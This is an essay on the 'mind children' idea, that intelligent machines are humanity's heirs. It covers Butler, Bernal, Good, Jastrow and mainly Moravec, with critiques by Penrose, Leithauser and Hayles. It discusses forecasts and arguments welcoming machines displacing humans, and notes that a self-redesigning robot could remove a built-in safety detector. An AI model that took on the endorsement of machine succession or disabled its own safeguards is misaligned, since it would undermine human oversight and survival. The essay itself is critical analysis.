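# Intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children": the idea among AI and robotics thinkers from the 1980s to the 2020s

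## The claim that machines are our offspring, and its roots before Moravec

"Mind children" is a name for future intelligent machines seen as humanity's offspring. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it as the title of a 1988 book. Since the late 1970s, a number of AI researchers, roboticists and technology executives have described machines in similar terms. Some of them have concluded that people should be content to hand the leading role on Earth to such machines, much as parents hand it to their children.

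Calling a robot a child of humanity assumes that what children learn matters more than the genes they inherit. Children get their genes from their parents, but they learn language, arithmetic, table manners and most of what they know from parents, teachers, books and neighbours. If engineers built a robot and taught it the same language and arithmetic, it would share much of that learning without having any of the genes.

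People who use the comparison usually assert more than this, so this section distinguishes three claims. The *descent claim* is that intelligent machines come from humanity in a way that makes them its descendants. The *displacement forecast* is that such machines will take over from humans as the main intelligent actors. *Endorsement* is the value judgement that this displacement is good, or that people should accept it with pride.

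Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A baker's son is her descendant whether or not he takes over the shop, and even if he is plainly going to take it over, she can think he will ruin it. Similarly, an engineer can regard a robot brought up on human language as an heir to human culture, yet expect it never to outthink a competent adult. Her colleague can expect robots to run the world by the end of the century and be horrified by the prospect. The forecast that machines will take over also doesn't depend on the claim that they are our descendants, because a machine that had learned nothing from people could displace them just as thoroughly.

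Keeping the claims separate matters because most parents hope their children will outdo them. A reader who accepts the word "child" can easily come to hope the same of machines, before anyone has shown that machines resemble children in the ways that make the hope reasonable. Forecasts of displacement also don't settle what would happen to people. After *succession*, the passing of the leading role from humans to machines, humans could be comfortable, captive or extinct.

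### What a machine could inherit

Genetic inheritance works by copying DNA. Selection keeps some of the small copying errors, and a species changes over many generations. Cultural inheritance passes on knowledge, skills and tools through learning and records, and *cultural evolution* is change in what is passed on. Cultural evolution can be much faster than genetic evolution. For example, a better way to smelt iron may spread within one lifetime to people unrelated to the inventor, and the next smith can deliberately improve it. The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, quoted in a review in The Spectator (1939), held that handing down experience first set people apart from the animals and gave them "a means of advance altogether faster and more sure than the evolutionary struggle".

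The claim that machines descend from us refers to this cultural channel. In the essay *After Life*, Moravec expected that once the minds people build match the minds they are born with, culture could break free of its "limiting Darwinian roots" and continue by purely cultural means. He borrowed the phrase "genetic takeover" for the replacement of DNA by culture and machines. But storing knowledge can't be enough to make a machine our offspring, because a library holds more human knowledge than any child and nobody calls it that. To be seriously considered our offspring, a machine would have to use what it received, add to it and pass it on.

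*Uploading*, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from brain to computer, would make the inheritance far more complete by including memories and character. It would then be unclear whether the machine was the person's descendant or the same person. *Merging* means that humans themselves become partly or wholly machine, so there is no separate heir. Those who want people to merge with machines and those who want to build separate machines and step aside may describe the same distant future, but they offer very different prospects to anyone alive today. Either route could lead to a *postbiological* world, in which the dominant intelligence no longer depends on living bodies.

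### Tool, rival, god, extension

The idea that machines are our offspring has always had competitors, and the most common is that they are tools or servants. On this view, a machine that took control from people would be a design failure. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people would one day hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

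The idea of the machine as a rival is older. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, a feature for Fortune, introduced the computer with references to the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Some people also hoped for a godlike machine. Darrach (1970), reporting on AI research for a magazine, met scientists who expected an intelligent machine to end war and poverty, and others who feared that "the godsend may become a Golem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend that gets out of hand. Moravec himself began with the machine as an extension of its user, writing in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that success in building thinking machines would extend the mind as engines had extended the muscles.

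These pictures differ most over what it would mean for machines to surpass people. If the machine is an extension of people, as a crane is of its driver, its greater strength doesn't mean that another being has surpassed them, and they have no reason to mind. If it is a rival, its gain is a human loss. Only the offspring picture has a separate being surpass people and gives them a reason to be glad, as parents are when their children outdo them. But it also implies duties, since parents owe their children care and most people think that grown children owe their parents something in return. A writer who uses the picture to argue that people should be glad also has to address these duties.

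### From Butler to Jastrow

The prediction that machines will displace people is much older than the comparison of machines to children. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler was an English sheep farmer, later a novelist, who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life after the vegetable and the animal, traces them all back to the lever, and describes the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, machines evolve according to their usefulness to people, as animals do by natural selection. He then asks what creature will succeed man as the dominant one on earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

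Butler expects machines to domesticate people, as people have domesticated horses and dogs, rather than slaughter them. He thinks people will probably be better off than in their present wild state, because the machines will need them to feed them, mend them and deliver their young. Butler sees that this would last only while the machines depended on people. He allows that they may one day develop reproductive organs of their own, and remarks that people are working towards it. He ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. If readers reply that this is impossible, he takes that as proof that their servitude has already begun.

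Taken at face value, Butler predicts with complete confidence that machines will displace humans, but refuses to endorse that outcome. It is unclear how much of this he meant. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of evolving machines, reports that commentators still disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin's theory or criticising it.

Butler hardly claims that machines descend from humans. His machines descend from other machines, with humans as their breeders and midwives. Around 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall similarly imagined a learning machine that built slightly varying copies of itself. The "descendants" he mentions, in a passage quoted in Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), are the machine's own. In a second letter to The Press in 1865, two years after calling for the destruction of every machine, Butler treated machines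 as extensions of humans and reversed the parent-child relation. "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", he wrote, meaning that tools are extra limbs and have reshaped the people who use them.

Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) starts from the human body, so its account includes the descent from humans that Butler's lacks. Bernal argues that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites, taking nine-tenths of the energy in his food. He predicts that an eminent physiologist will eventually break his neck, have to choose between his body and his life, and keep his brain alive in an apparatus. Bernal then imagines this becoming a normal stage of life. People would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in the flesh, on dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart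 and lungs, and wire it to whatever eyes, ears and limbs its work required.

Brains wired to instruments can also be wired to one another. In the resulting compound minds, newer members replace older ones who die, while the memories pass into a shared store. Finally, synthetic parts replace the brain cells themselves, and the new life "conserves none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

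This is merging carried almost as far as uploading. Bernal also reaches the postbiological idea, since he thinks beings living in empty space would increasingly feel the advantage of having no organic material in them. His version of the descent claim is very strong, because the successors are people altered a piece at a time, or later members of minds that people began. He has little interest in a separate artificial line. He expects humans to make living things, but to keep them "ancillary to human activity" and not let them evolve freely outside experiments. The weak point in his account is that he gives no argument for his claim that replacing the cells would preserve the continuity of consciousness. Without that continuity, the "spirit" of the old life may stop.

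Bernal gives the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance", and he thinks humanity would more likely split than change as a whole. Perhaps a tenth of the population, the scientists and those who think like them, would transform themselves. The rest might keep the Earth, living in "a human zoo" so well managed that they never noticed they were in one. He also considers a harsher outcome, in which the better organised beings reduce the others' numbers "in self-defense".

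Bernal makes the claim of descent and a hedged forecast, and he leans toward endorsing the scheme without committing himself. He calls normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and says that daring is the essential quality of life, which sounds like approval. But he ends his chapter on the scheme's likelihood by asking whether people who can now see this future will turn away from it, and he doesn't answer.

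Butler's machines could not breed without human help. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) removed that limit. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones again, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. His argument assumes, though he doesn't say so alongside it, that the machines' ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them.

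Good's paper contains much of the material for a claim that machines are our descendants. He expects the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement. He compares teaching it to teaching a child, and thinks man will probably build it "in his own image". But Good draws no conclusion about descent from this likeness. He values the machine for what it would do for people, and opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early. He cites an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggests that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He then admits that he is uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. The ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make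 only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good firmly predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence, but he treats the displacement of people as a possibility to guard against.

The comparison of machines to children appeared in 1978, ten years before Moravec's book, in Robert Jastrow's Time essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*. Jastrow, then director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, described the computer as "Child of man's brain rather than his loins", destined to become man's salvation in a complicated world. He estimated that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, or about ten-thousandfold in total, while the human brain had not changed in gross size for 100,000 years. He expected silicon to begin to match the brain in the 1990s, which was too early.

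The phrase comes at the end of a passage in which Jastrow sets out the view of John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, that humans and computers will live in symbiosis, each dependent on the other. Jastrow may therefore be putting an idea that is partly Kemeny's into his own words. He doesn't develop the phrase, but goes straight on to say that the partnership won't last very long and that a new species will "arise out of man", more likely of silicon than of flesh. He thus claims in passing that machines descend from us and forecasts at length that they will displace us, although he expects the new species to take about a million years to evolve.

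Jastrow's endorsement is plainer in a Penthouse interview of the same year, parts of which the blog Afflictor reprints. Asked whether the computer beings will triumph in the end, he says yes, as the mammals triumphed over the dinosaurs, and calls it "the next stage of perfection". The comparison does not fit his view that the new species will arise out of man, since mammals took over the places dinosaurs had left rather than descending from them. He also says that the silicon beings will have no human emotions, but perhaps pleasures of their own in beauty and in the order of the universe, which leaves very little for them to have inherited from humans.

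Jastrow based the forecast mainly on a trend. In *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) he read the history of life as a steady climb towards greater intelligence and inferred that "mankind is destined to have a still more intelligent successor". A paleontologist who reviewed the book for the New York Review of Books in April 1982 rejected the inference. He objected that life is a branching bush and that most of its branches show no such climb. Bacteria and blue-green algae were the only life on Earth for five-sixths of life's history, he argued, and look much the same at the end of it as at the beginning, while insects do very well without becoming more intelligent. He added that even a real trend in biology would not be evidence about industry, since "Computers do not breed" and biological evolution depends on reproduction and natural selection.

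This objection is decisive against the argument from trend. The reviewer still thought the forecast might be right, and he called Jastrow's pages on machines that match and exceed the human mind "conceivably correct in outline". The objection is weaker against the claim that machines are our descendants, if that claim rests on culture, because people can pass on a language without having children. Jastrow never developed this cultural version. He described machines as arising from people and succeeding them, but said almost nothing about what they would inherit.

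## Hans Moravec's argument in his early essays and Mind Children

While Jastrow was telling readers of *Time* about silicon successors, Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford, was working out what such successors would inherit. He was also building a robot that steered by television camera and took about five hours to get through a cluttered obstacle course. He later ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) gave the idea its name, but most of the book's argument about machine heirs is already in two essays from his student years.

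Moravec dated the earlier essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, 21 July 1976. He reworked it in September 1977 in *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977) and revised it again in 1978. The science fiction magazine Analog printed it in February 1979, according to *Hans P. Moravec*, the publication list on his website. The 1978 version mentions a chess tournament of March 1977, so its phrases about offspring may also have been written after July 1976. The part about moving a mind into a computer probably does date from 1976. In *MindChildren*, the blogger ^z, a Caltech student in the 1970s, remembers exchanging email with Moravec around 1976 and receiving an article on transferring a living brain neuron by neuron.

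In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) restated the case for readers interested in space travel, though the anthology containing the essay did not appear until January 1982. Moravec's idea of machines as offspring first appeared in print a year after Jastrow's and almost ten years before *Mind Children*.

### Why machines would inherit

Moravec starts from the speed of cultural evolution. He describes it as working like genetic evolution, by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes from different lines. Culture evolves faster because people can predict how simple trials will turn out and can exchange results on a massive scale. Its gains speed it up further, since a larger and richer population with better communications can run more experiments.

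Evolution and engineering can both produce something as complicated as a brain because they build in stages. Suppose a device has twenty parts, with ten options for each. That gives 100 billion billion possible designs, far too many to try. A designer who first perfects four sub-assemblies of five parts each needs 100,000 trials for each one, or 400,000 in all, and comparatively few more to fit them together. The result will probably be clumsier than the best possible design, but working in stages makes the search feasible. Natural evolution also had to work this way, from proteins to cells to organs. Moravec infers that matching what evolution has produced can't be impossibly hard for engineers.

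Moravec adds that considerable intelligence has evolved several times. Octopuses and humans share only a remote ancestor, something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves. Yet an octopus in a Cousteau film, after much fruitless probing, pulled the cork out of a fishbowl to get the lobster inside. This is decent evidence that problem-solving evolves fairly easily, but weaker evidence that the ability to build up a technological culture over generations does, and the argument depends most on that ability. Moravec concedes that only one species has built such a culture.

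Moravec expected engineers to build machines as clever as people within decades. These machines would cost less than people to produce and maintain, could specialise, and would work tirelessly in places where keeping a human alive is very expensive. Most importantly for Moravec, their owners could use them as programmers and engineers to improve the machines' own design. Good had already described this loop in his account of an intelligence explosion, and Moravec added a reason why nobody would opt out of it.

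Moravec argues that societies compete under evolutionary pressure just as organisms do, and that those able to keep up the fastest expansion eventually dominate. If the United States alone gave up technological development, he argues, it would succumb to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the social ideals behind the decision would then cease to matter in the world.

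Moravec thinks the pressure to use machines instead of people would be greatest in space. By his figures, the Apollo programme put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, while the Viking project landed machines on Mars for one billion. A human colony needs air, pressure and a substitute for gravity. A robot factory in the asteroids needs raw material and sunlight, and part of its output can be more robots. The first societies in space would mix humans and machines, but as the machines improved, the humans would become what Moravec calls "a parasitic drag". Communities with more machines per person would grow faster, and the ratio of people to machines would approach zero, until "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe". He calls these heirs the "rapidly evolving progeny of our minds".

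The ratio of humans to machines can approach zero even while the human population grows. If the human population doubled every fifty years and the machine population every five, then after a century there would be four times as many people and about a million times as many machines. Moravec accepts this, remarking that humans in space won't necessarily become fewer. But he also warns that intelligent machines threaten our existence, however benevolent they are, because they can live in the same ecological niche. The growth argument implies that machines will make up most of civilisation, but it doesn't establish whether the human minority will be safe.

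Moravec's argument also assumes that no one can restrain the fastest growers. He treats a worldwide decision to stop as "some evil and unlikely miracle" and hardly considers anything between a complete halt and a race. Governments could, for instance, permit robot mines but forbid factories that reproduce without limit. He may be right that someone would eventually break such a rule, but his argument depends on this and he doesn't defend it. The word "parasitic" similarly assumes, without argument, that the purpose of a space settlement is to grow. If its purpose is to support people, they are like passengers on a ship, who slow it down but are the reason for the voyage.

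### The genetic takeover

At the first workshop on artificial life, held in Los Alamos in 1987, Moravec presented the same history using terms from a theory of the origin of life. "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway" appeared in the proceedings (Moravec 1989).

The phrase comes from A. G. Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, who proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. A growing crystal can repeat irregularities in its own structure, and when it breaks, the pieces keep the pattern. Some patterns would have spread better than others, so natural selection could have begun before DNA existed. On this hypothesis, some clays gained an advantage by helping to form organic molecules. Those molecules eventually became able to copy themselves better than the clay did and without its help, and they replaced it as the carrier of heredity.

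Moravec thinks that a second change of carrier is under way. In the book, he writes that humans evolved from organisms defined almost totally by their genes, but now also rely on a growing body of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. So far this culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings". He says that dependence will end when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. At that point, "our DNA will find itself out of a job", and culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

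Those three abilities are a useful test because a very clever machine can still lack one of them. A computer that designs its own successor but needs people to mine the copper and run the power station hasn't completed the takeover. It still depends on people, as Butler's machines depended on their human breeders and mechanics.

The comparison with clay supports Moravec's forecast that machines will displace us better than it supports his claim that they will be our descendants. In Cairns-Smith's hypothesis, the organic molecules that took over heredity from clay did not need to copy its patterns and could start with their own. Machines that took over from us in that way could owe their existence to humanity and still inherit very little from it. Unlike the molecules, Moravec's machines would start out full of human knowledge, but it is unclear how long they would keep it, and calling the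 change a "takeover" gives no reason to expect that they would.

### Why Moravec thinks people should be glad

So far this is a forecast, and Moravec knows that it sounds bleak. He answers that it "may not be as bad as it sounds" and gives his reasons in a single paragraph, which comes down to four premises:

1. Biology has already committed each of us to dying.
2. Whatever immortality we can hope for lies in our children and our culture.
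3. The bigger, more diverse and more competent our offspring are, the better they will cope with catastrophes.
4. The machines can take along everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes, and could rebuild a human community from it.

He concludes that we should be happy to see our culture become as capable as possible, even though that means handing it to machines.

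The fact that everyone dies is a much better guide to what a person should expect for herself than to what she should want for humanity. A woman of eighty who knows she will not see the next century can still care very much whether there are any people in it. Moravec also withdraws the premise that everyone must die almost as soon as he uses it, since he goes on to offer a procedure that could make personal death "virtually meaningless".

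Moravec's claim about immortality covers children as well as culture, but his conclusion covers only culture. For most people the two are not interchangeable. Parents who had lost their daughter would not be much consoled by the survival of their culture. Moravec can fill this gap only by counting the machines as children, but that repeats his claim that they are our descendants, which he can't use to prove that they deserve a parent's feelings. His premise will persuade readers who already care more about the growth of knowledge than about any family, but it gives others no reason to change their minds.

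The argument from catastrophe is much better. Moravec's list includes a deadly virus, an asteroid, an invasion from the stars and the sun going nova. The sun is not the kind of star that goes nova, but the asteroid is a fair example, and a civilisation spread over many worlds would survive disasters that would destroy one confined to Earth. But this is a reason for people to spread out and become more competent, with machines to help them. It favours machines over people only if human settlements are too slow and expensive. It also gives little reason to hurry, and Moravec's haste comes instead from the race between societies. Bigger disasters happen less often, as he says himself, so a civilisation that spent an extra thousand years getting its heirs right would run only slightly more risk from asteroids.

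Most of the comfort in Moravec's argument depends on the machines preserving us. In the Analog essay, he writes that the machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should" take along what we value. In the anthology essay, he writes that the machine civilisation "will certainly take along everything we consider important", but he adds no argument to support the greater certainty.

Several steps separate the two versions. Even if machines can store a human mind, it is a further claim that doing so would benefit them. That claim is plausible for a while, since human science and engineering would be useful to machines that had nothing better, but it becomes less plausible as the machines improve. A civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than ours may have as little use for an accountant's memories as a modern shipyard has for a Bronze Age boatbuilder's notes. And even if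 keeping the records does benefit the machines, they may not realise it, or may have other uses for the storage.

Moravec's own account of competition makes the problem worse. He predicts that human communities will lose out because supporting people slows growth. An archive of several billion minds would also use resources, and a society that deleted it could expand a little faster. He could fairly reply that a record takes far fewer resources to keep than a living human, so the pressure to get rid of it would be far weaker. But weaker pressure doesn't justify "will certainly". For that, he would need machines that valued humanity for its own sake, and neither essay explains how to build them.

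Even if the machines kept a record of everything, being recorded is not much like being alive. The record would be worth keeping, but the people might still be gone. In both essays the machines could reconstitute human beings "if an appropriate circumstance ever arose", and presumably the machines would judge when it had.

### Uploading as the alternative to heirs

This offers nothing to readers who want to see the future in person. Moravec calls them "the egomaniacs among us" in the Analog essay. In the anthology version he includes himself, writing that some of us "don't take kindly to being upstaged by our creations".

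Moravec thinks that the machines' great advantage is how fast they improve, so people could keep up only by becoming able to change in the same way. He considers genetic engineering but rejects it as building robots out of protein, which is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure. He adds that second-rate superhumans would threaten existing people just as much as first-rate ones. He sees some merit in moving a living brain into a manufactured body, much as Bernal had imagined, but this would not raise the brain's intelligence. The remaining option is to move the mind out of the brain.

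In Moravec's thought experiment, a fully conscious patient lies in an operating theatre beside a computer with no program in it. A robot surgeon opens the skull, works out the structure and chemistry of a clump of about a hundred neurons without damaging them, and writes a program that models the clump's behaviour. Fine wires give the program the same inputs as the neurons, so that patient and surgeon can check whether it responds in the same way. Tiny relays then let the program replace the clump whenever the patient presses a button. The patient switches back and forth and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump.

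Eventually the computer does the work of the whole brain. Moravec says the patient has never lost consciousness or even their "train of thought". The surgeon then disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

If a machine scanned the brain in one go and started the program in the next room, the patient would still be lying on the table, and it would be strange to tell him that he had moved. Gradual replacement avoids this problem because it creates no second person and has no moment at which the first plainly stops. But the problem returns after the operation, when Moravec describes copying the program into other machines and radioing it to the Moon while the original keeps running. Two copies would then have equally good claims to be the patient, and Moravec cheerfully calls both "you", although their memories would differ from that point on and they could disagree about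 everything.

Uploading is an alternative to having heirs because it benefits the person who would otherwise be left behind. Someone who accepts it joins the robots, so he doesn't need to care about their success as a parent would or trust them to keep good records. Uploading is therefore a form of merging with machines, and it doesn't support the view that people should be content to step aside.

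Over a longer period, the difference between being uploaded and being succeeded by a mind child shrinks. An uploaded person can think a thousand times faster, edit himself, and exchange memories with other people. Nobody could hold all of civilisation's knowledge, so he would have to choose what his mind contained, and other people's skills would often be better than his own. Moravec expects the temptation to substitute them to be overwhelming. Eventually "you will remember mostly other people's experiences", and individuals will give way to larger communal minds, perhaps including dolphins and giant squid. In the Analog essay, Moravec asks only for a way to keep our essential humanness "at least temporarily until we think of something better". Someone who uploads to avoid being replaced by machines therefore gets a longer and more interesting life, but eventually merges into a mind that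 may be no closer to him than a mind child would have been.

### What the book adds

Much of this reappears in *Mind Children*, some of it nearly word for word. The largest change in how Moravec compares machines to offspring is that he now describes them as having a childhood. He writes that the machines of his time need "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn", but that within the next century they will mature to become as complex as humans, and then into something beyond anything we know.

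In the essays, people produced the machines' ancestors and then fell behind. The idea of parental care gives people a role between those two stages, and suggests that how they carry it out may affect how the machines turn out. Moravec's plan for robot software, quoted in Leithauser's (1989) New Yorker review *No Loyalty to DNA*, shows what this could mean in practice. Robots would have two kinds of internal message. A "pleasure" message would make the current activity more likely to continue, and a "pain" message would tend to interrupt it. A large, dangerous robot that received a pain message whenever it detected a human would become shy of people and so less likely to injure them.

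This is a sensible way to train a household robot, but it is much less reassuring for a machine that can redesign itself, because such a machine could remove the detector. Leithauser instead points out that Moravec soon drops the quotation marks around "pleasure" and "pain" and writes as though the words meant the same for a robot as for a person. If they do not, the machine resembles a child much less than Moravec's wording suggests.

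In the same book Moravec foresees humanity "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and "usurped" by its artificial offspring. "Usurped" is an odd word for offspring, since a usurper seizes what an heir would have received. Moravec is gentler in the prologue, where he compares people to aged parents who fade away while their children make their own lives. He also returns there to his more cautious claim about preservation, that the machines will be able to remember us and will benefit from doing so.

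The book also has a new argument about death. Moravec observes that our genes usually survive us, reshuffled in our children and relatives, while "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". He would like to correct this imbalance. The complaint is a real one, but a robot brought up on the general culture would not carry a dead person's memories either. Only uploading would do that, so the argument supports uploading rather than building robot heirs.

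Moravec also describes other ways to upload a mind. In one, a person wears a recording device for years, and its data become the memory of a new mind. In another, surgeons connect a computer to the corpus callosum, the main connection between the halves of the brain. The computer monitors the signals passing through, builds a model of its owner's thinking, gradually adds messages of its own, and takes over functions as the ageing brain loses them. The recorder seems a much weaker case for survival than the surgery. It would capture what the person saw and did, but a detailed enough biography could include most of that, and nobody would think its subject had survived because of it.

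Readers disagreed about what Moravec was predicting. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1988) wrote that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec had opted for symbiosis. This is hard to reconcile with a human race that has been swept away, but the mistake is understandable because much of the book is about things people would use: remote-controlled robots, computer glasses and minds in new bodies. Moravec promises people that they can join the machines but also says that they will be replaced, so readers can come away with whichever prediction they prefer.

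John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and one of Moravec's thesis advisers, recommended that Harvard University Press publish the book in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986). He expected it to stretch many people's imaginations, but he wanted Moravec to be "more frank about its wishful thinking", especially about very small computers. He also suggested a fuller treatment of the question "What am I?", which critics later focused on most.

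### Penrose on consciousness

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in *Matter Over Mind* (Penrose, 1990). He had just published *The Emperor's New Mind*, which attacked the view that thinking is computation. He found the brain surgery in Moravec's book horrific, and he also argued against Moravec's ideas.

Moravec intends the patient's button to show that nothing has been lost. Penrose replies that a person might well not notice when a small part of his cortex stops working. As the surgeon removes more, less of the person is left to notice anything, so his awareness could disappear without his detecting a change, and he would be gone whatever the computer did afterwards.

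This is a serious problem for the thought experiment. If the program copies the neurons' outputs perfectly, the patient will report no difference whether or not his awareness is fading, because those outputs include the ones that move his mouth. The button can therefore show that the program works but not that the patient is still conscious, and improving the button wouldn't change this. A defender of Moravec can reply that consciousness would be very peculiar if it could fade in this way, because the patient would go on sincerely describing a vivid inner life, for what look like the same reasons as before, while being increasingly wrong about it.

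Penrose's main complaint is that Moravec takes strong AI for granted without telling readers that it is controversial. According to strong AI, the brain's activity is computation, and any sufficiently elaborate computation of the right kind is conscious, whatever hardware performs it. Penrose contrasts this with two other positions. The philosopher John Searle accepts that a computer could in principle simulate a brain and control a robot just as a human would, but denies that it would feel or understand anything. Penrose himself holds that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce, so ordinary computers will never achieve real understanding.

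Penrose admits that if strong AI is correct, people would ultimately have to face something like Moravec's future. If Penrose is correct, computers stay subordinate and humans continue to guide them. Searle's position most undermines Moravec's endorsement of this future. If Searle is correct, machines would outdo us and take over, as Moravec predicts, and carry our science and music into the galaxy, but they would not be conscious, so nobody would hear the music. If people had also given up their bodies, Penrose writes, consciousness on this planet would have "surrendered to being ruled by insentient robots". Moravec's forecast could still come true, since an unconscious factory can multiply as fast as a conscious one, but his reasons for welcoming it would no longer hold. It is difficult to see why anyone should take a parent's pride in a child with no inner life.

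Moravec wrote an open letter to Penrose in February 1990, which appeared in print as *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (Moravec, 1992). He addressed Searle's view in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999* (Moravec, 1999). Searle's best-known argument imagines a man who follows rules for answering Chinese questions without understanding the language. Moravec considered this absurd, because a human might need 50,000 years of rote work, and billions of notes, to produce each second of intelligent conversation. Nobody has a clear picture of such a process, which is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the man in the room. But its slowness neither supports nor undermines Searle's claim that following rules isn't enough for understanding.

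Another reply came from outside academia. In *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec*, a message to an internet discussion group on nanotechnology, Lovejoy (1990) asked why engineers couldn't build artificial brains using whatever physics natural brains use. The group's moderator pointed out that Penrose allows for this if anyone discovers the physics. So even on Penrose's view, machine heirs could be conscious, although they would not be computers as we know them. Lovejoy also saw that Searle's possibility is harder to dismiss. He wrote that we can test behaviour but can't even define consciousness, so we might build machines that lacked it and never find out.

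Penrose had good reason to accuse Moravec of mixing established science with speculation. Moravec suggests in the book that future computers could reconstruct the dead by running the laws of physics backwards from the present. Penrose calls this "a total misconception", because nobody could ever measure the present state accurately enough, and more computer power wouldn't help. The mistake matters to the case for welcoming machine successors, because resurrection is its largest promise of preservation, and without it whatever the machines don't record in time is lost.

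### Mortality and the body

Leithauser doubts that people whose minds were uploaded would still be human, even if the operation worked. He suggests that mortality shapes our lives so thoroughly that they would be unrecognisable without it, and that humanity may make itself extinct by becoming immortal. Much of the art we have kept, from *Gilgamesh* to *Hamlet*, moves us because we share its makers' helplessness before death. The point applies even more strongly to machine heirs, since they would never have been mortal. They could store every line of *Hamlet* without understanding why it matters to us. Moravec could answthat inheriting a culture has never required living as one's ancestors did. Modern readers can appreciate Homer without having fought in the kind of war he describes, though they do know that they will die.

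The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles attacked the idea that a mind could move to an entirely different medium and stay the same, as if it had no connection with a body. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she recalls coming across Moravec's surgery scene, seeing his dream as a nightmare, and wondering how someone so intelligent could believe this.

Hayles traces the belief to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information mathematically. Shannon wanted to know how much a telephone line could carry, so he could measure a message by how far it narrows down the possibilities and ignore its meaning and the material of the wire. This worked extremely well for telephones. Hayles argues that people then went from leaving the material out of the definition to believing that information exists without any material, and from there to believing that a person is information.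 But information always exists in some physical form. Engineers can disregard that form when they design a telephone system, but this doesn't show that it makes no difference to a mind.

Moravec has a partial defence against this. His uploaded patient gets a new body with new senses, so he isn't proposing a mind without a body. In the book he also takes the body's contribution to thought seriously. Leithauser quotes him calling deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because a billion years of experience in sensing and moving supports it. Moravec had learned this from robots that could not cross a room. But he holds that the experience of sensing and moving is encoded in the sensory and motor parts of the brain, where a surgeon could copy it along with the rest.

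Hayles would not accept that the brain holds the whole mind. In Moravec's thought experiment, the surgeon models clumps of neurons and connects them by wire, then discards the glands, the gut and the rest of the body on the assumption that good artificial parts can replace them. Perhaps they can, but the thought experiment was meant to establish this, and Moravec assumes it when he says that there should be no difference.

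Her objection is strongest against uploading and the promise that machines will preserve "the information in our minds". It is weaker against the simpler claim that machines will be our descendants, because culture has passed between different bodies, and through clay tablets and paper, for thousands of years. But some of what people teach their children is hard to separate from having a body like theirs. A robot could learn everything ever written about comforting a frightened child, but it would still lack arms that the child recognised as arms and any memory of having been small.

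## Moravec's forecasts and his later account of life beside robot descendants

Moravec's case for welcoming mind children is more pressing if engineers will build them soon, and he thought they probably would. He based this forecast mainly on an estimate of how much computing a brain does, which he worked out in the 1970s and was still revising in 2003. In the 1990s he also described, in much more detail than before, how people would live once machines had overtaken them.

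### How much computing a brain does

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls disagreeing with John McCarthy at Stanford. McCarthy thought existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec's work on robot vision had convinced him otherwise. A single image from a robot's camera contained a million points. His computer took seconds just to go through them once, and hours to match the views from two eyes, while a person does far more every tenth of a second.

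In the Analog essay, Moravec quantifies this impression. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain, so he treats what a person sees as a picture of a million points. Thin layers of neurons near the retina perform simple operations on the whole picture, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as one of these layers, so he estimates that it performs a thousand operations on each picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million points.

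Moravec used the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, for comparison. Even with a hand-tuned program, it needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it would have to be 1.6 million times as fast to do 10,000 of them in one second. He reduced this figure by a factor of about ten, because a program could skip operations on parts of the picture where they weren't needed, and settled on 100,000 PDP-10s for human vision. The estimate assumes that the whole visual cortex computes as intensively as the layers near the retina, which researchers understood best.

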